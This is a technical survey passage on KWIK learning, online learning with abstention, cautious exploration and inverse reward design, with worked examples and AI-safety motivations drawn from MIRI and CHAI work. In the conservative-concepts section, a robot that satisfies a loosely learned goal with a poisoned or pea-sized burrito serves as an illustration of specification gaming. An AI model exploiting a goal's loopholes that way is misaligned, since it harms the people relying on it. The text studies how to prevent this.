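The enumeration algorithm applies the same idea to any finite class of hypotheses, as long as the observations contain no noise. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. When a new input arrives and these hypotheses all predict the same label, the learner gives that label. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", sees the correct label and discards every hypothesis that was wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, and the true one always remains, so a learner that starts with |H| hypotheses gives this answer at most |H| − 1 times.

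Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who either person is. With n patrons, there are n(n − 1) ways to assign the two roles. For ten patrons, that gives 90 hypotheses, and the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group of patrons might need to say it 1,024 times.

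Suppose there are only three patrons, Al, Bo and Cy, which gives six hypotheses. On the first night, Al and Bo come in. Some hypotheses predict a fight and others don't, so the learner answers "I don't know". A fight breaks out, so the instigator must be Al or Bo and the peacemaker must be Cy, which leaves two hypotheses. On the second night, Al and Cy come in. Both hypotheses predict peace, so the learner does too, although it still can't name the instigator. On the third night, Al comes in alone and the two hypotheses disagree, so the learner says "I don't know" for the second and last time.

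Infinite classes can also have small bounds. Suppose the rover has to predict its distance from a hidden radio beacon on flat ground. One measured distance places the beacon on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third, taken off the line through the first two positions, determines which point is correct. The rover therefore needs to say "I don't know" at most three times. After two measurements, it can predict the distance from anywhere on that line, because every point on the line is equally far from both candidates.

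These bounds depend on H excluding most functions. If H contained every possible function, surviving hypotheses would disagree about every input the learner had not yet seen, so the learner could only memorise. A designer who wants the learner to generalise has to rule out some functions in advance.

### Learning from noisy observations

When observations are noisy, one label no longer settles a question. The simplest case is a biased coin. The learner has to predict the probability of heads to within ε, but it sees only individual tosses. Li and colleagues give the bound

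B(ε, δ) = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ).

The learner needs 185 tosses to estimate the probability of heads to within 0.1 with a 5 per cent chance of failure, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within 0.01. It can then stop saying "I don't know", even though it can never predict a toss, because it only has to predict the probability. The framework thus separates epistemic uncertainty from chance.

Noise makes the navigation problem much harder too. With d features and exact costs, the learner needs to say "I don't know" at most d times. With noisy costs, the known bound on that number grows as d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the permitted error ε multiplies the bound by 16. The algorithm predicts only if it has enough earlier observations close to the new input and those observations are suitable for estimating the weights by least squares.

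A larger learner can combine many of these small ones. An MDP has one transition probability for each combination of state, action and next state, and a learner can treat each probability as a separate coin. The rover's MDP, with three states and the actions left, right and wait, has 27 of them. To estimate all 27 to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, the learner may have to answer "I don't know" up to 350 times for each.

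A learner can also combine classes of hypotheses when it is unclear which one contains the truth. In the noise-free version, it runs one KWIK learner per class and predicts only when they all give the same answer. Li and colleagues give an example with two classes. In one, the output is the input's distance from an unknown point on a line, and in the other, it is a linear function of the input. Suppose the inputs 2 and 8 have outputs 2 and 4. The first learner infers that the unknown point is 4, and the second that the function is x/3 + 4/3. For the input 1, they predict 3 and 5/3. Each prediction is the only one in its class that fits the data, but because the two differ, the combined learner answers "I don't know". It then observes the output 3 and discards the linear class.

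### Exploring the unknown or avoiding it

A KWIK learner identifies what it has not yet learned, but the framework does not make an agent cautious. Its best-known use is to direct agents toward the unknown. R-max, an algorithm Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, treats each state and action as unknown until it has enough observations of it and, like other optimistic algorithms, sends the agent to whatever is still unknown. According to *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012), an R-max-style agent can be built around any KWIK learner that models the environment. Such an agent, with high probability, takes only a polynomial number of suboptimal actions.

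Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee does not count the lasting loss from entering a trap. At the rover's junction, a KWIK learner would correctly answer "I don't know" for both paths, and R-max would then send the rover down one of them.

The navigation agent was optimistic in the same way when it treated the unknown cost as zero. If the weights had been [1, 0, 2], its first trip would have looked the same, but the top path would have cost 16. The agent would have taken that path once, at a cost 3 higher than necessary, and then gone back to the middle path. A pessimistic agent, which assumes that unknown edges have high costs, never takes the top path, so it avoids the cost of 16 but misses the better route when the top path costs 12. An agent that can ask a mentor about the edge avoids both losses.

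The protocol doesn't specify where the labels come from. B(ε, δ) limits the number of questions the agent asks a mentor, or the number of experiments it runs if it gets labels by trying actions, as R-max does. Answering up to 350 questions about one transition may be tedious for a mentor, but a rover can't learn about the pit by driving into it that many times.

### The price of never being wrong

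Any KWIK algorithm can become a mistake-bound algorithm with the same bound by guessing whenever it would have said "I don't know". Converting in the other direction can make the bound exponentially larger. One example is learning a conjunction, a rule such as "the valve is open and the pump is on" that is true only if every condition holds. With n yes-or-no variables, a learner that guesses "false" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues report that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "I don't know" answers, because a "false" label doesn't reveal which condition failed. With 40 variables, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "I don't know" answers.

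*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives a starker example. Suppose exactly one setting of 20 switches opens a lock, and the learner has to predict whether each setting it sees will open it. A learner that predicts "no" until it is wrong makes one mistake and then knows the answer. A KWIK learner has to answer "I don't know" to every new setting, up to 1,048,575 times.

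Whether this is excessive depends on how much harm the mistake would do. If the special setting released a crane's load instead of opening a lock, the guesser would make its only mistake the one time the prediction mattered.

Sayedi and colleagues looked for a compromise by allowing the learner k mistakes. Suppose there are 10,000 hypotheses and the learner may be wrong once. For each input, the learner counts how many surviving hypotheses make each prediction. If the minority has at least 100 members, it answers "I don't know", and the label removes at least 100 hypotheses whichever side is right. This can happen at most 100 times. If the minority is smaller, the learner predicts with the majority. A mistake then leaves fewer than 100 hypotheses, and the learner switches to ordinary enumeration. In total it answers "I don't know" fewer than 200 times, compared with up to 9,999 times for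 a learner that may never be wrong.

Adjusting the threshold during learning reduces the bound to about √(2|H|), or 141. Allowing k mistakes gives a bound of (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)), which is 64 for two mistakes and 40 for three. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. A person with one egg has to try every floor in turn, but a person with two can skip floors until the first egg breaks and then use the second to check the floors in between.

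The algorithm must track every hypothesis, which is impractical for large classes, but the paper also gives fast algorithms for particular classes. Suppose a dish causes an allergic reaction if it contains at least one of a patient's unknown allergens, out of n ingredients. A laboratory reports the truth after each answer. If a dish contains a known allergen, or only ingredients already cleared, the learner can be certain. Otherwise, it counts the ingredients it is unsure about. If there is just one, it answers "I don't know", and the report shows whether that ingredient is an allergen. If there are two or more, it predicts a reaction. If that prediction is wrong, all the ingredients in the dish are safe, so each mistake clears at least two new ones. A learner that makes M mistakes therefore says "I don't know" at most n − 2M times, or 12 times with 20 ingredients and 4 mistakes.

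All of these mistakes are false alarms. The learner never predicts that a dish is safe when it isn't, so the relaxation does the patient little harm. The learner with 10,000 hypotheses can wrongly predict that a dish is safe, because it follows the majority whatever the prediction is. Sayedi and colleagues also reveal the correct answer after every prediction, so a mentor would have to check them all and would save no time. Li and colleagues reveal it only after "I don't know".

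Li and colleagues left open whether some measure of a class's complexity could determine its KWIK bound, as Littlestone's dimension determines the best possible mistake bound. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) extends that measure to learners that may both make mistakes and abstain.

A learner might also name several possible outputs instead of committing to one, as Kosoy (2025) studies in *Ambiguous Online Learning*. Such a prediction is correct if it includes the actual output and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proves that, for any hypothesis class, the best possible number of mistakes over N steps is constant, proportional to √N or equal to N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

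### When no hypothesis is true

The guarantee of accuracy depends on realizability, as the bar example shows. Suppose there is no peacemaker, and Al starts a fight whenever he is in the bar. When Al and Bo come in on the first night, the learner sees a fight and concludes, as before, that Cy is the peacemaker. On the second night, Al and Cy come in. Both surviving hypotheses predict peace, so the learner does too, but a fight breaks out. Under the protocol, the learner gets no feedback after a prediction, so it never finds out about the fight and keeps predicting peace whenever Al and Cy are together.

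If h* is outside H, the learner notices only if the labels it sees eventually eliminate every hypothesis. Li and colleagues require the bound on "I don't know" answers to hold even then, but they don't require the predictions to be accurate. They listed a version of KWIK for this setting as an open problem.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, extend KWIK to the case where even the best hypothesis has some error. They show that an efficient learner in this setting still yields an efficient reinforcement-learning agent, but that learning can be substantially slower even on simple problems. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, note that the number of labels needed in this setting may grow exponentially with the number of features, even when all the hypotheses are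 linear. In the navigation example, where one hypothesis was exactly right, the learner needed only one label per feature.

### Asking a mentor which action is better

Nagarajan and Ravindran's *KWIK Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies KWIK to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a reward function from a mentor's behaviour. Many methods ask for full demonstrations, some of them redundant, or let the agent ask about any state, including states that can never occur. The agent in this paper asks only about states it reaches, and only when it can't compare the actions available there.

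The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights, as in the navigation example. In each state, the agent compares two actions, using a KWIK learner to predict which has the higher long-run value. If the learner answers "I don't know", the mentor says which is better. The agent then compares the better action with the next one, and so on until it has considered them all.

An agent could need exponentially many questions to get every comparison right, because two actions may be almost equally good. Nagarajan and Ravindran therefore allow any number of mistakes, as long as each involves two actions whose values differ by no more than a small margin. With five actions, the agent makes four comparisons, so if the margin is 0.05, its final choice is at most 0.2 worse than the best action.

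They argue that such an agent avoids dangerous actions that the mentor could have prevented. But they prove a bound on the number of questions only for learners with a one-dimensional input, and leave algorithms for several features to future work. The agent also needs to know the long-run features of every action in advance. For example, it must already know which path leads to the pit, though it may be unsure how much the mentor dislikes the pit.

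### Inductive ambiguity

Taylor and colleagues brought KWIK into AI safety in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They wanted guarantees strong enough for systems where a single mistake could be catastrophic, such as a guarantee of no significant mistakes after a certain period, and they cited KWIK as a precedent.

They call the problem inductive ambiguity identification. A system should recognise when its training data leave the right answer open, and query a person only then. They illustrate it with an old parable about an army neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect brightness. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told them of a similar case in his laboratory, where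 a classifier seemed to recognise types of insect on microscope slides but was relying on the size of the bubbles, which varied with the day each slide was made.

A KWIK learner would handle the parable correctly if it had one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness. Both fit the training data but disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the learner would ask for a label. *Inductive ambiguity*, an entry on LessWrong, says a human learner might describe the difference in words and ask which category was meant, or make new pictures that tell the candidates apart. It adds that noticing such an ambiguity is not obviously the same problem as learning a category from as few labels as possible.

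Taylor and colleagues found different problems with the alternatives. Neural networks were notoriously overconfident. A Bayesian classifier can be uncertain about the role of brightness only if it has a variable for brightness. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time, which is not enough when even one error is unacceptable. Most methods that select which examples to have labelled assume either that the hypotheses are very simple or that new inputs will resemble the training data. The second assumption fails if, for example, the Soviets learn about the classifier and start disguising their tanks.

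KWIK handles changing inputs, but in 2016 efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets or linear functions of a few variables. A classifier for photographs needs far richer hypotheses. The realizability assumption is also harder to defend outside toy problems. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the same agenda, points out that a learner can only consider hypotheses small enough for it to represent, so the actual universe won't be among them.

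The talk proposes a weaker assumption, called a grain of truth. Suppose the correct labelling comes from an unknown "true" prior P, while the learner has a different prior Q. The learner's prior must satisfy Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for some fixed k and every labelling f. If k is 100 and P gives a labelling a probability of 0.5, Q must give it at least 0.005. The learner can be wrong about how likely each labelling is, but it can't dismiss any that are likely under P. MIRI reported early results suggesting that a learner could do well under this assumption and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases.

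### Conservative concepts

A classifier can also cause trouble when a system uses it as a goal. Suppose someone shows a robot five burritos and five other objects and asks it to make a burrito. The simplest rule that separates the two groups probably doesn't test for poison, because none of the ten objects was poisonous. If the robot satisfies the rule with the least effort, it may produce a toxic burrito or one the size of a pea. Adding a poisoned burrito to the negative examples might rule out that poison but not others.

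Taylor and colleagues propose giving such systems conservative concepts, which exclude unusual cases. The concept should be narrow enough that anything the robot makes under it is an ordinary burrito, but not so narrow that it accepts only exact copies of the original five, which would prevent the robot from making a sixth. In MIRI's talk, which uses sandwiches as the example, it is acceptable for such a system to reject some good sandwiches, because wrongly accepting a toxic one is worse.

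Ambiguity identification leads directly to one definition of a conservative concept, as the set of unambiguous positive examples. For a KWIK learner, these are the examples that every surviving hypothesis accepts. Suppose a person confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit a concept, and the surviving hypotheses are "odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19". All three accept 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, so these seven numbers make up the conservative concept. The learner would have to ask about 9 and 21.

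If "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is also a hypothesis, the concept shrinks to those four numbers. The system's caution therefore depends on which hypotheses its designers include. If they include too many, the system can never make a new burrito, but if they include too few, all the hypotheses may accept the same poisoned burrito. Taylor and colleagues were unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts form a natural category.

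The hypotheses also have to describe burritos, not pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Even then, a powerful optimiser searches for the highest-scoring option among all those the concept allows. If any of those options is dangerous, the search may well find it.

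## Online learning with the option to abstain

A KWIK learner must never be wrong, and it receives a label each time it says "I don't know". Many systems operate under different conditions. For example, a voice assistant that asks its user to rephrase a question wastes a little time and never learns whether its first guess was right. For such systems, designers set one penalty for abstaining and another for errors, and the learner tries to keep the total penalty low.

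### Chow's rule

In the simplest case, the classifier already knows the probability of each label and has nothing to learn. Suppose an error incurs a loss of 1 and abstaining incurs a loss of c. If the most likely label has probability p, predicting it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should abstain when p is below 1 − c. The rule comes from C. K. Chow, whose *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) derives the optimal tradeoff between errors and rejections. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* attributes the cost-based model to the same paper.

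Suppose a rover has one driving mode for sand and another for rock. Crossing a patch of ground in the wrong mode incurs a loss of 1, and driving around it incurs a loss of 0.2, so the rover should cross only if it is at least 80 per cent sure of the ground type. At 90 per cent, the expected loss from crossing is 0.1. At 70 per cent it is 0.3, so the detour is better. A detour with a loss above 0.5 would never be worth taking, because the rover can always choose the mode for the likelier ground type, which has a probability of at least 0.5.

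Chow's rule does not depend on why p is low. If sand and rock look identical under dust and are equally common there, the rover will avoid dusty patches forever, even after it has learned all it can from its camera. The rule also needs accurate probabilities. A classifier that reports 95 per cent confidence when it is right 70 per cent of the time will make predictions in cases where it should abstain.

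### Experts that may abstain

Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, replace the known probabilities with a set of K experts. The learner has to find the best expert while it works. Each expert consists of a predictor h and an abstention function r. It abstains on an input x if r(x) ≤ 0 and otherwise predicts with h. One natural choice is r(x) = |h(x)| − θ, which makes the expert abstain when its score is within θ of the boundary between the two labels. If y is the true label, the expert's abstention loss is

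L = ℓ(y, h(x)) if r(x) > 0, and L = c if r(x) ≤ 0.

Here ℓ is a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. On each round, the learner sees the input, picks an expert and follows its recommendation. Regret in this setting compares the learner with the best expert in the set.

If the chosen expert predicts, the learner sees the true label and can compute every expert's loss. If the chosen expert abstains, the learner sees no label and knows only that each abstaining expert has a loss of c. Cortes and colleagues represent this with a feedback graph, which has an arrow from one expert to another if choosing the first reveals the loss of the second. Experts that predict on the current input have arrows to every expert, while those that abstain have arrows only to each other. The graph changes with the input because the set of abstaining experts does.

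Their first algorithm, EXP3-ABS, assumes nothing about where the inputs come from. It picks experts at random, favouring those with low estimated losses, and corrects for the rounds it cannot see. If the experts that predict on some input had a total probability of 1/4 of being chosen, and one of them does get chosen, the algorithm multiplies their observed losses by four. On average, this makes up for the three times in four when it would have seen nothing. Its regret is at most

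√(2(c² + 1) T log K).

With c = 0.2, 2,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 398, or 0.04 per round.

### Why extending UCB-N fails

Regret can grow much more slowly, in proportion to log T, when input-label pairs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. UCB-N (Caron et al., 2012) achieves this for a fixed feedback graph. It records each expert's average observed loss, with a margin of error that shrinks as observations accumulate. It then picks the expert with the lowest plausible loss (the average minus the margin) and updates its records for every expert whose loss the graph reveals.

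The obvious extension uses the graph for the current input, but this can bias the averages. Imagine that half the rover's patches are in sunlight and half in shadow, and that it has two experts with these average losses:

| Expert | Sunlight | Shadow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 (abstains) | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |

B is better overall, but an early run of sunlit patches can make A look better, and the rover then follows A. In sunlight it observes both experts' losses, but in shadow A abstains, so the rover never learns that B would have been right. B's recorded average loss stays near 0.3, and the rover loses an extra 0.05 per round for as long as it runs.

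Optimism usually prevents this, because the margin of a neglected option stays wide until the algorithm tries it again. But the rover gets another observation of B from every sunlit patch, so the margin narrows around the wrong value. Cortes and colleagues prove that this kind of bias can lead to linear regret with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

### How UCB-GT corrects the bias

One remedy is to keep an arrow from one expert to another only if the second abstains everywhere the first does. Choosing the first then reveals the second's loss whatever the input, so the sample is not skewed. In the example, this rule removes the arrow from A to B but keeps the one from B to A. The rover then updates B only on rounds when it follows B, and B's margin stays wide enough for the rover to try B again.

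This is safe but wastes information. UCB-GT, the main algorithm in the paper, also adds an arrow if past inputs suggest that the first expert almost never abstains when the second predicts. When that rare case occurs, the learner has no label and records a loss of 0 for the second expert. This makes the second expert look slightly better than it is, so the learner may choose it too often, but choosing it reveals its real losses. The threshold for adding an arrow keeps the accumulated error within the margin of error. With 2,000 experts, the threshold is so strict that a single recorded case removes the arrow during the first 10,000 rounds.

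Both remedies have a regret bound of order

Σ over groups of (max Δ / min Δ²) log T + K,

where Δ is the gap between an expert's average loss and the best expert's. The maximum and minimum are over the experts in a group, and a group is a set of experts that all reveal each other's losses. Plain UCB learns about one expert at a time, so each expert is its own group. If 2,000 experts with similar gaps form 20 groups, the main term is about a hundredth as large. UCB-GT has more arrows than the safe graph, so it can form fewer, larger groups.

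Cortes and colleagues tested these algorithms for 10,000 rounds on each of ten data sets. Eight came from the public UCI repository, one was synthetic, and one contained photographs of horses and boats from the CIFAR collection. They made 2,000 experts by pairing each of 100 random linear classifiers with 20 abstention rules, and set c to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. UCB-GT had lower regret than plain UCB and the safe version of UCB-N on every data set for every value of c. On most data sets it performed nearly as well as an unrealistic learner that receives the label even after abstaining, so the missing labels had little effect on its performance.

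The experiment's design helped, because experts with the same abstention rule, 100 for each rule, always reveal each other's losses. This gives the safe graph about 200,000 arrows from the start. UCB-GT's graph had between one and three million, out of a possible four million. The ranking was the same when the experts abstained according to their own confidence instead. But low regret here means only that the learner did nearly as well as the best of the 2,000 experts, which may itself have done badly.

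### Trading abstentions against mistakes

A designer who can't assign a numerical penalty to errors may prefer to limit their number. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri keep the setting of Sayedi and colleagues, in which the learner may make at most k mistakes and sees the correct label on every round. Their extended dimension is the largest total of mistakes and abstentions that an adversary can force on a learner that stays within this limit. Their algorithm does as well in the worst case as any deterministic learner can. For each possible answer, it computes the dimension of the hypotheses that would remain in the worst case, then gives the answer with the lowest result.

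For thresholds, they calculate the dimension exactly. Suppose the rover slips on any slope steeper than some limit, which is one of 10,000 candidate values. If it may never be wrong, it can be forced to abstain 9,999 times. Allowing one mistake lowers this maximum to 140, two lower it to 39, and three to 22. The general bound from Sayedi and colleagues was looser, at 64 abstentions with two mistakes and 40 with three.

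The mistake budget must also cover any exceptions to the true rule. Suppose the rover's only hypothesis is "the ground is firm", and this is true with up to three exceptions. If the rover may make only two mistakes, an adversary can make its first two predictions wrong. One exception may remain, so the rover cannot risk a prediction on any new patch. Each time it abstains, it learns that the patch was firm, but the next one could still be the exception, so it abstains forever. With a budget of three, it can predict "firm" every time.

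If the slope limit can be any real number, the extended dimension is infinite for every finite budget, because the adversary can always pick a slope between the remaining candidates. Few environments are that hostile on every round. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes that ordinary inputs come independently from one distribution, but an adversary may insert any number of others. The labels are always correct, but the learner never finds out which inputs were inserted. It receives a penalty of 1 for a mistake on any input or for abstaining on an ordinary one, and no penalty for abstaining on an inserted one.

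In this model, the rover can judge slopes without making mistakes. It predicts "safe" for slopes gentler than one it knows is safe, predicts "slip" for slopes steeper than one it knows is slippery, and abstains in between. The nth ordinary slope falls in this gap only if it is the closest so far to the true limit on its own side, which has probability at most 2/n. Over 10,000 rounds, these probabilities add up to fewer than 20 abstentions on ordinary slopes on average, and inserted slopes can only narrow the gap.

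With richer classes, a learner that predicts only when all the surviving hypotheses agree abstains too often. For example, if there might be a second, narrow range of slippery slopes, it could lie between almost any two slopes known to be safe. Goel and colleagues therefore assume the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. The learner measures the flexibility of the surviving hypotheses as the probability that they can label k random ordinary inputs in every possible way. For each new input, it calculates how much of this flexibility would remain under each label. If at least 60 per cent would remain under both, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more. Each mistake then removes at least 40 per cent of the flexibility, which limits how many mistakes the learner can make. It also rarely abstains on ordinary inputs.

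The bounds depend on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Over T rounds, the learner makes at most d² log T mistakes and 6d wrongful abstentions on average. For d = 3 and 10,000 rounds, that is at most 83 mistakes and 18 wrongful abstentions. These bounds hold even if the learner sees no label after abstaining.

### When the learner doesn't know what is ordinary

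Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that when the learner doesn't know the distribution, the combined number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions must grow at least as fast as √T over T rounds, even for some classes of VC dimension 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove a trade-off between the two. For any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force an average of at least T^α/32 mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 wrongful abstentions. Over a million rounds with α = 1/2, that means an average of at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 wrongful abstentions.

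Yu and Blanchard also give a learner that works for every class with a finite VC dimension, as long as the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. When they balance the two kinds of error, both grow roughly as T^(3/4). For such adversaries, *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves a lower bound and gives a learner that matches it across the whole range of trade-offs.

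All these results assume that some hypothesis in the class is exactly right. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows arbitrary labels and counts only the mistakes beyond those of the best hypothesis. The method uses brackets, which are pairs of rules that enclose a hypothesis. For example, "slips above 20 degrees" and "slips above 22 degrees" enclose "slips above 21 degrees". This bracket predicts when its two rules agree and abstains between 20 and 22 degrees, so it never makes more mistakes than the 21-degree rule.

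The learner divides the run into blocks and abstains throughout the first. At the start of each later block, it builds new brackets whose two rules agree on every input so far. Ordinary inputs resemble earlier ordinary inputs, so few of them fall between the rules. Within the block, the learner shifts weight away from brackets that make mistakes. With a balanced setting, extra mistakes and wrongful abstentions both grow as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. That is 10,000 in a million rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the class. The method covers linear classifiers and some neural networks.

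Montasser proves nearly the same bounds for learners that see no label after abstaining, though the comparison then covers only the rounds on which the learner predicts. Such a learner still sees the inputs, which are all it needs to build brackets, so it can learn which inputs are ordinary even while it abstains.

### When one error can cost any amount

Ten thousand mistakes in a million rounds may be a good result if each one reduces the total reward by 1, but not if one of them wrecks a rover the agent controls. In the model Liaw and Plaut study, abstaining gives a reward of 0 and no information, while committing to an existing policy gives a reward of at most 1 and can lose any amount. Earlier work with a safe fallback generally limited the loss on each step and assumed a known safety margin, so the agent could risk exploring at random some of the time.

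Liaw and Plaut instead assume that the reward for committing changes with distance at a rate of at most L (a Lipschitz assumption). Because committing is beneficial at the familiar reference point, the expected loss at distance D from it is less than L × D. An agent that knows L can therefore limit its expected loss by committing only near that point. They also assume that inputs are i.i.d. (drawn independently from one fixed distribution), so the agent's actions don't affect later inputs, and past inputs are a fair sample of future ones.

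Before it starts, the agent sets a trusted region around the reference point with a radius of ln T, where T is the planned number of steps. It always abstains outside this region. It divides the inside into small cubes and commits in each one until committing looks harmful even on an optimistic estimate from the rewards received there. It then abstains in that cube permanently.

In a one-dimensional case where committing has an expected reward of 1 − |x|, an agent that plans for 10,000 steps has a region extending 9.2 units each way, and no single commitment has an expected loss much above 8.2. Planning for a million steps extends the region to 13.8 units and raises the largest expected loss to about 12.8. Because a run a hundred times as long allows single losses only about one and a half times as large, the average loss from exploring can go to zero as runs get longer.

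For inputs with n dimensions and reward noise of size σ, Liaw and Plaut prove that the regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T).

The comparison is with the better action on each input. The first term is the loss from exploring inside the region. The second is the reward the agent may give up by abstaining outside it, at most 1 per step. Both terms are sublinear because, for any fixed distribution, the share of inputs beyond ln T goes to zero as T grows.

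The convergence can be very slow. Over a million steps, the power of T in the first term is 10,000 in one dimension and about 316,000 in ten, and the logarithmic factor makes the term larger. The second term is a problem when extreme inputs are common. Under a standard Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, 6.9 per cent of inputs fall outside the region for a run of 10,000 steps, and 4.6 per cent do for a run of a million.

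An agent that always abstains never incurs a loss, but it gives up the rewards near the reference point at a constant rate. With Cauchy inputs and a reward of 1 − |x|, it forgoes about 0.28 per step, or 140,000 over 500,000 steps. Liaw and Plaut simulated this case and found that the agent that always abstains had linear regret, while a standard optimistic algorithm and an agent that always commits did far worse. Their cautious algorithm did well here and in three other settings, including two where committing is always best. They offer the simulations only as illustrations, and found no other risk-sensitive algorithm that they could compare fairly with theirs.

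The guarantee also depends on what counts as irreparable. A loss of 10,000 ruins a run of 10,000 steps but matters little over a hundred million. In a trap, however, the loss keeps growing for as long as the agent runs. The i.i.d. assumption rules out traps.

### Staying cautious forever

An agent that learns nothing while it abstains may never find out that its caution was unnecessary. If committing always gives a reward of 1 and the inputs follow the Cauchy distribution, the agent abstains on about 46,000 of its million steps. It has no more evidence about distant inputs at the end than it had at the start, so it has no reason to stop abstaining on them.

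The trusted region grows with the planned length of the run, not with experience during it. An agent that doesn't know how long it will run can plan for some number of steps, then start again with a plan twice as long. Each doubling adds 0.69 to the region's radius. The agent would need a plan of about 5 × 10²¹ steps to try an input 50 units away.

The same problem can arise inside the region. If bad luck makes a good cube look harmful, the agent stops committing there and never collects the evidence that would correct the error. Liaw and Plaut keep this unlikely by requiring strong evidence before the agent stops. The probability that any cube's average is ever misleading is at most 1/T.

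The rover that abstained in shadow was stuck for a similar reason, but optimism could free it because a wrong prediction would lose at most 1. Optimism about an input 50 units away could lose up to 50L. As a safer alternative, Liaw and Plaut suggest extending the trusted region around any cube that proves beneficial. If L is 1 and committing yields 0.5 at some point, it can't be harmful within 0.5 units of that point. An agent could keep expanding the region this way until it reached a belt where committing yields 0. Committing might be beneficial beyond the belt, but the agent could not find out without taking a risk or asking a mentor.

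## Inverse reward design: treating the stated reward as evidence

Most of the agents described so far assume that their reward accurately measures what people want, even if they are uncertain how much reward an action will bring. But an engineer writes the reward function with particular situations in mind and leaves things out. Inverse reward design makes the agent uncertain about the reward function itself, and treats the function the engineer wrote as evidence about the one the engineer meant.

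The method grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog essay, mentions a program that used a skilled pilot's flights to fill in the unknown values in a model of helicopter flight and then flew the helicopter on its own. Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function, because many reward functions have the same best policy. For example, a driver who always chooses dirt over grass may dislike grass slightly or intensely.

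### The designer's reward as an observation

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She designs its reward function with only dirt and grass in mind, and it works well on both. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. Its terrain classifier was not trained on lava and produces an arbitrary output, so the reward for crossing lava is also arbitrary, and the robot may drive into it.

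Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the stated reward function a proxy. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores higher under the true reward. Alice's choice is therefore evidence about dirt and grass but not about lava, because a proxy that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour on her maps.

The rewards are weighted sums of features. If φ lists how many cells of each terrain a path crosses, the path's reward is w·φ, where w holds the weight of each terrain. Let φ(v) be the average feature counts that the robot would produce in training if it followed proxy v. The probability that a designer whose true weights are w chooses v is

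P(v | w) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ over all proxies u of exp(β w·φ(u)).

The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the designer almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

Suppose β is 1 and Alice can choose between only two proxies, one that sends the robot along dirt and one that sends it over grass. Under hypothesis A, the dirt path is worth 2 more than the grass path. Under hypothesis B, they are worth the same. Alice would choose the dirt proxy with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, under A and 0.5 under B. If the agent starts at even odds and Alice chooses the dirt proxy, the agent's posterior for A rises to 0.64. Without Z, a hypothesis that made every path worth 100 would score higher than both, although it would give Alice no reason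 to prefer either proxy.

Z also makes the calculation hard. It covers every proxy the designer could have written, often infinitely many, and the agent has to solve a planning problem to find φ(u) for each one. The agent can't drop Z as a constant, because Z depends on w.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first sums over a random sample of proxies, plus the hypothesis the agent is currently scoring, instead of over all proxies. The second sums over the paths available in training instead of over proxies. In effect, the agent works out how it would have behaved in training under Alice's proxy, treats that behavior as β demonstrations from an expert, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. The more the agent trusts Alice as a designer, the larger β is.

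### Why uncertainty alone does not produce caution

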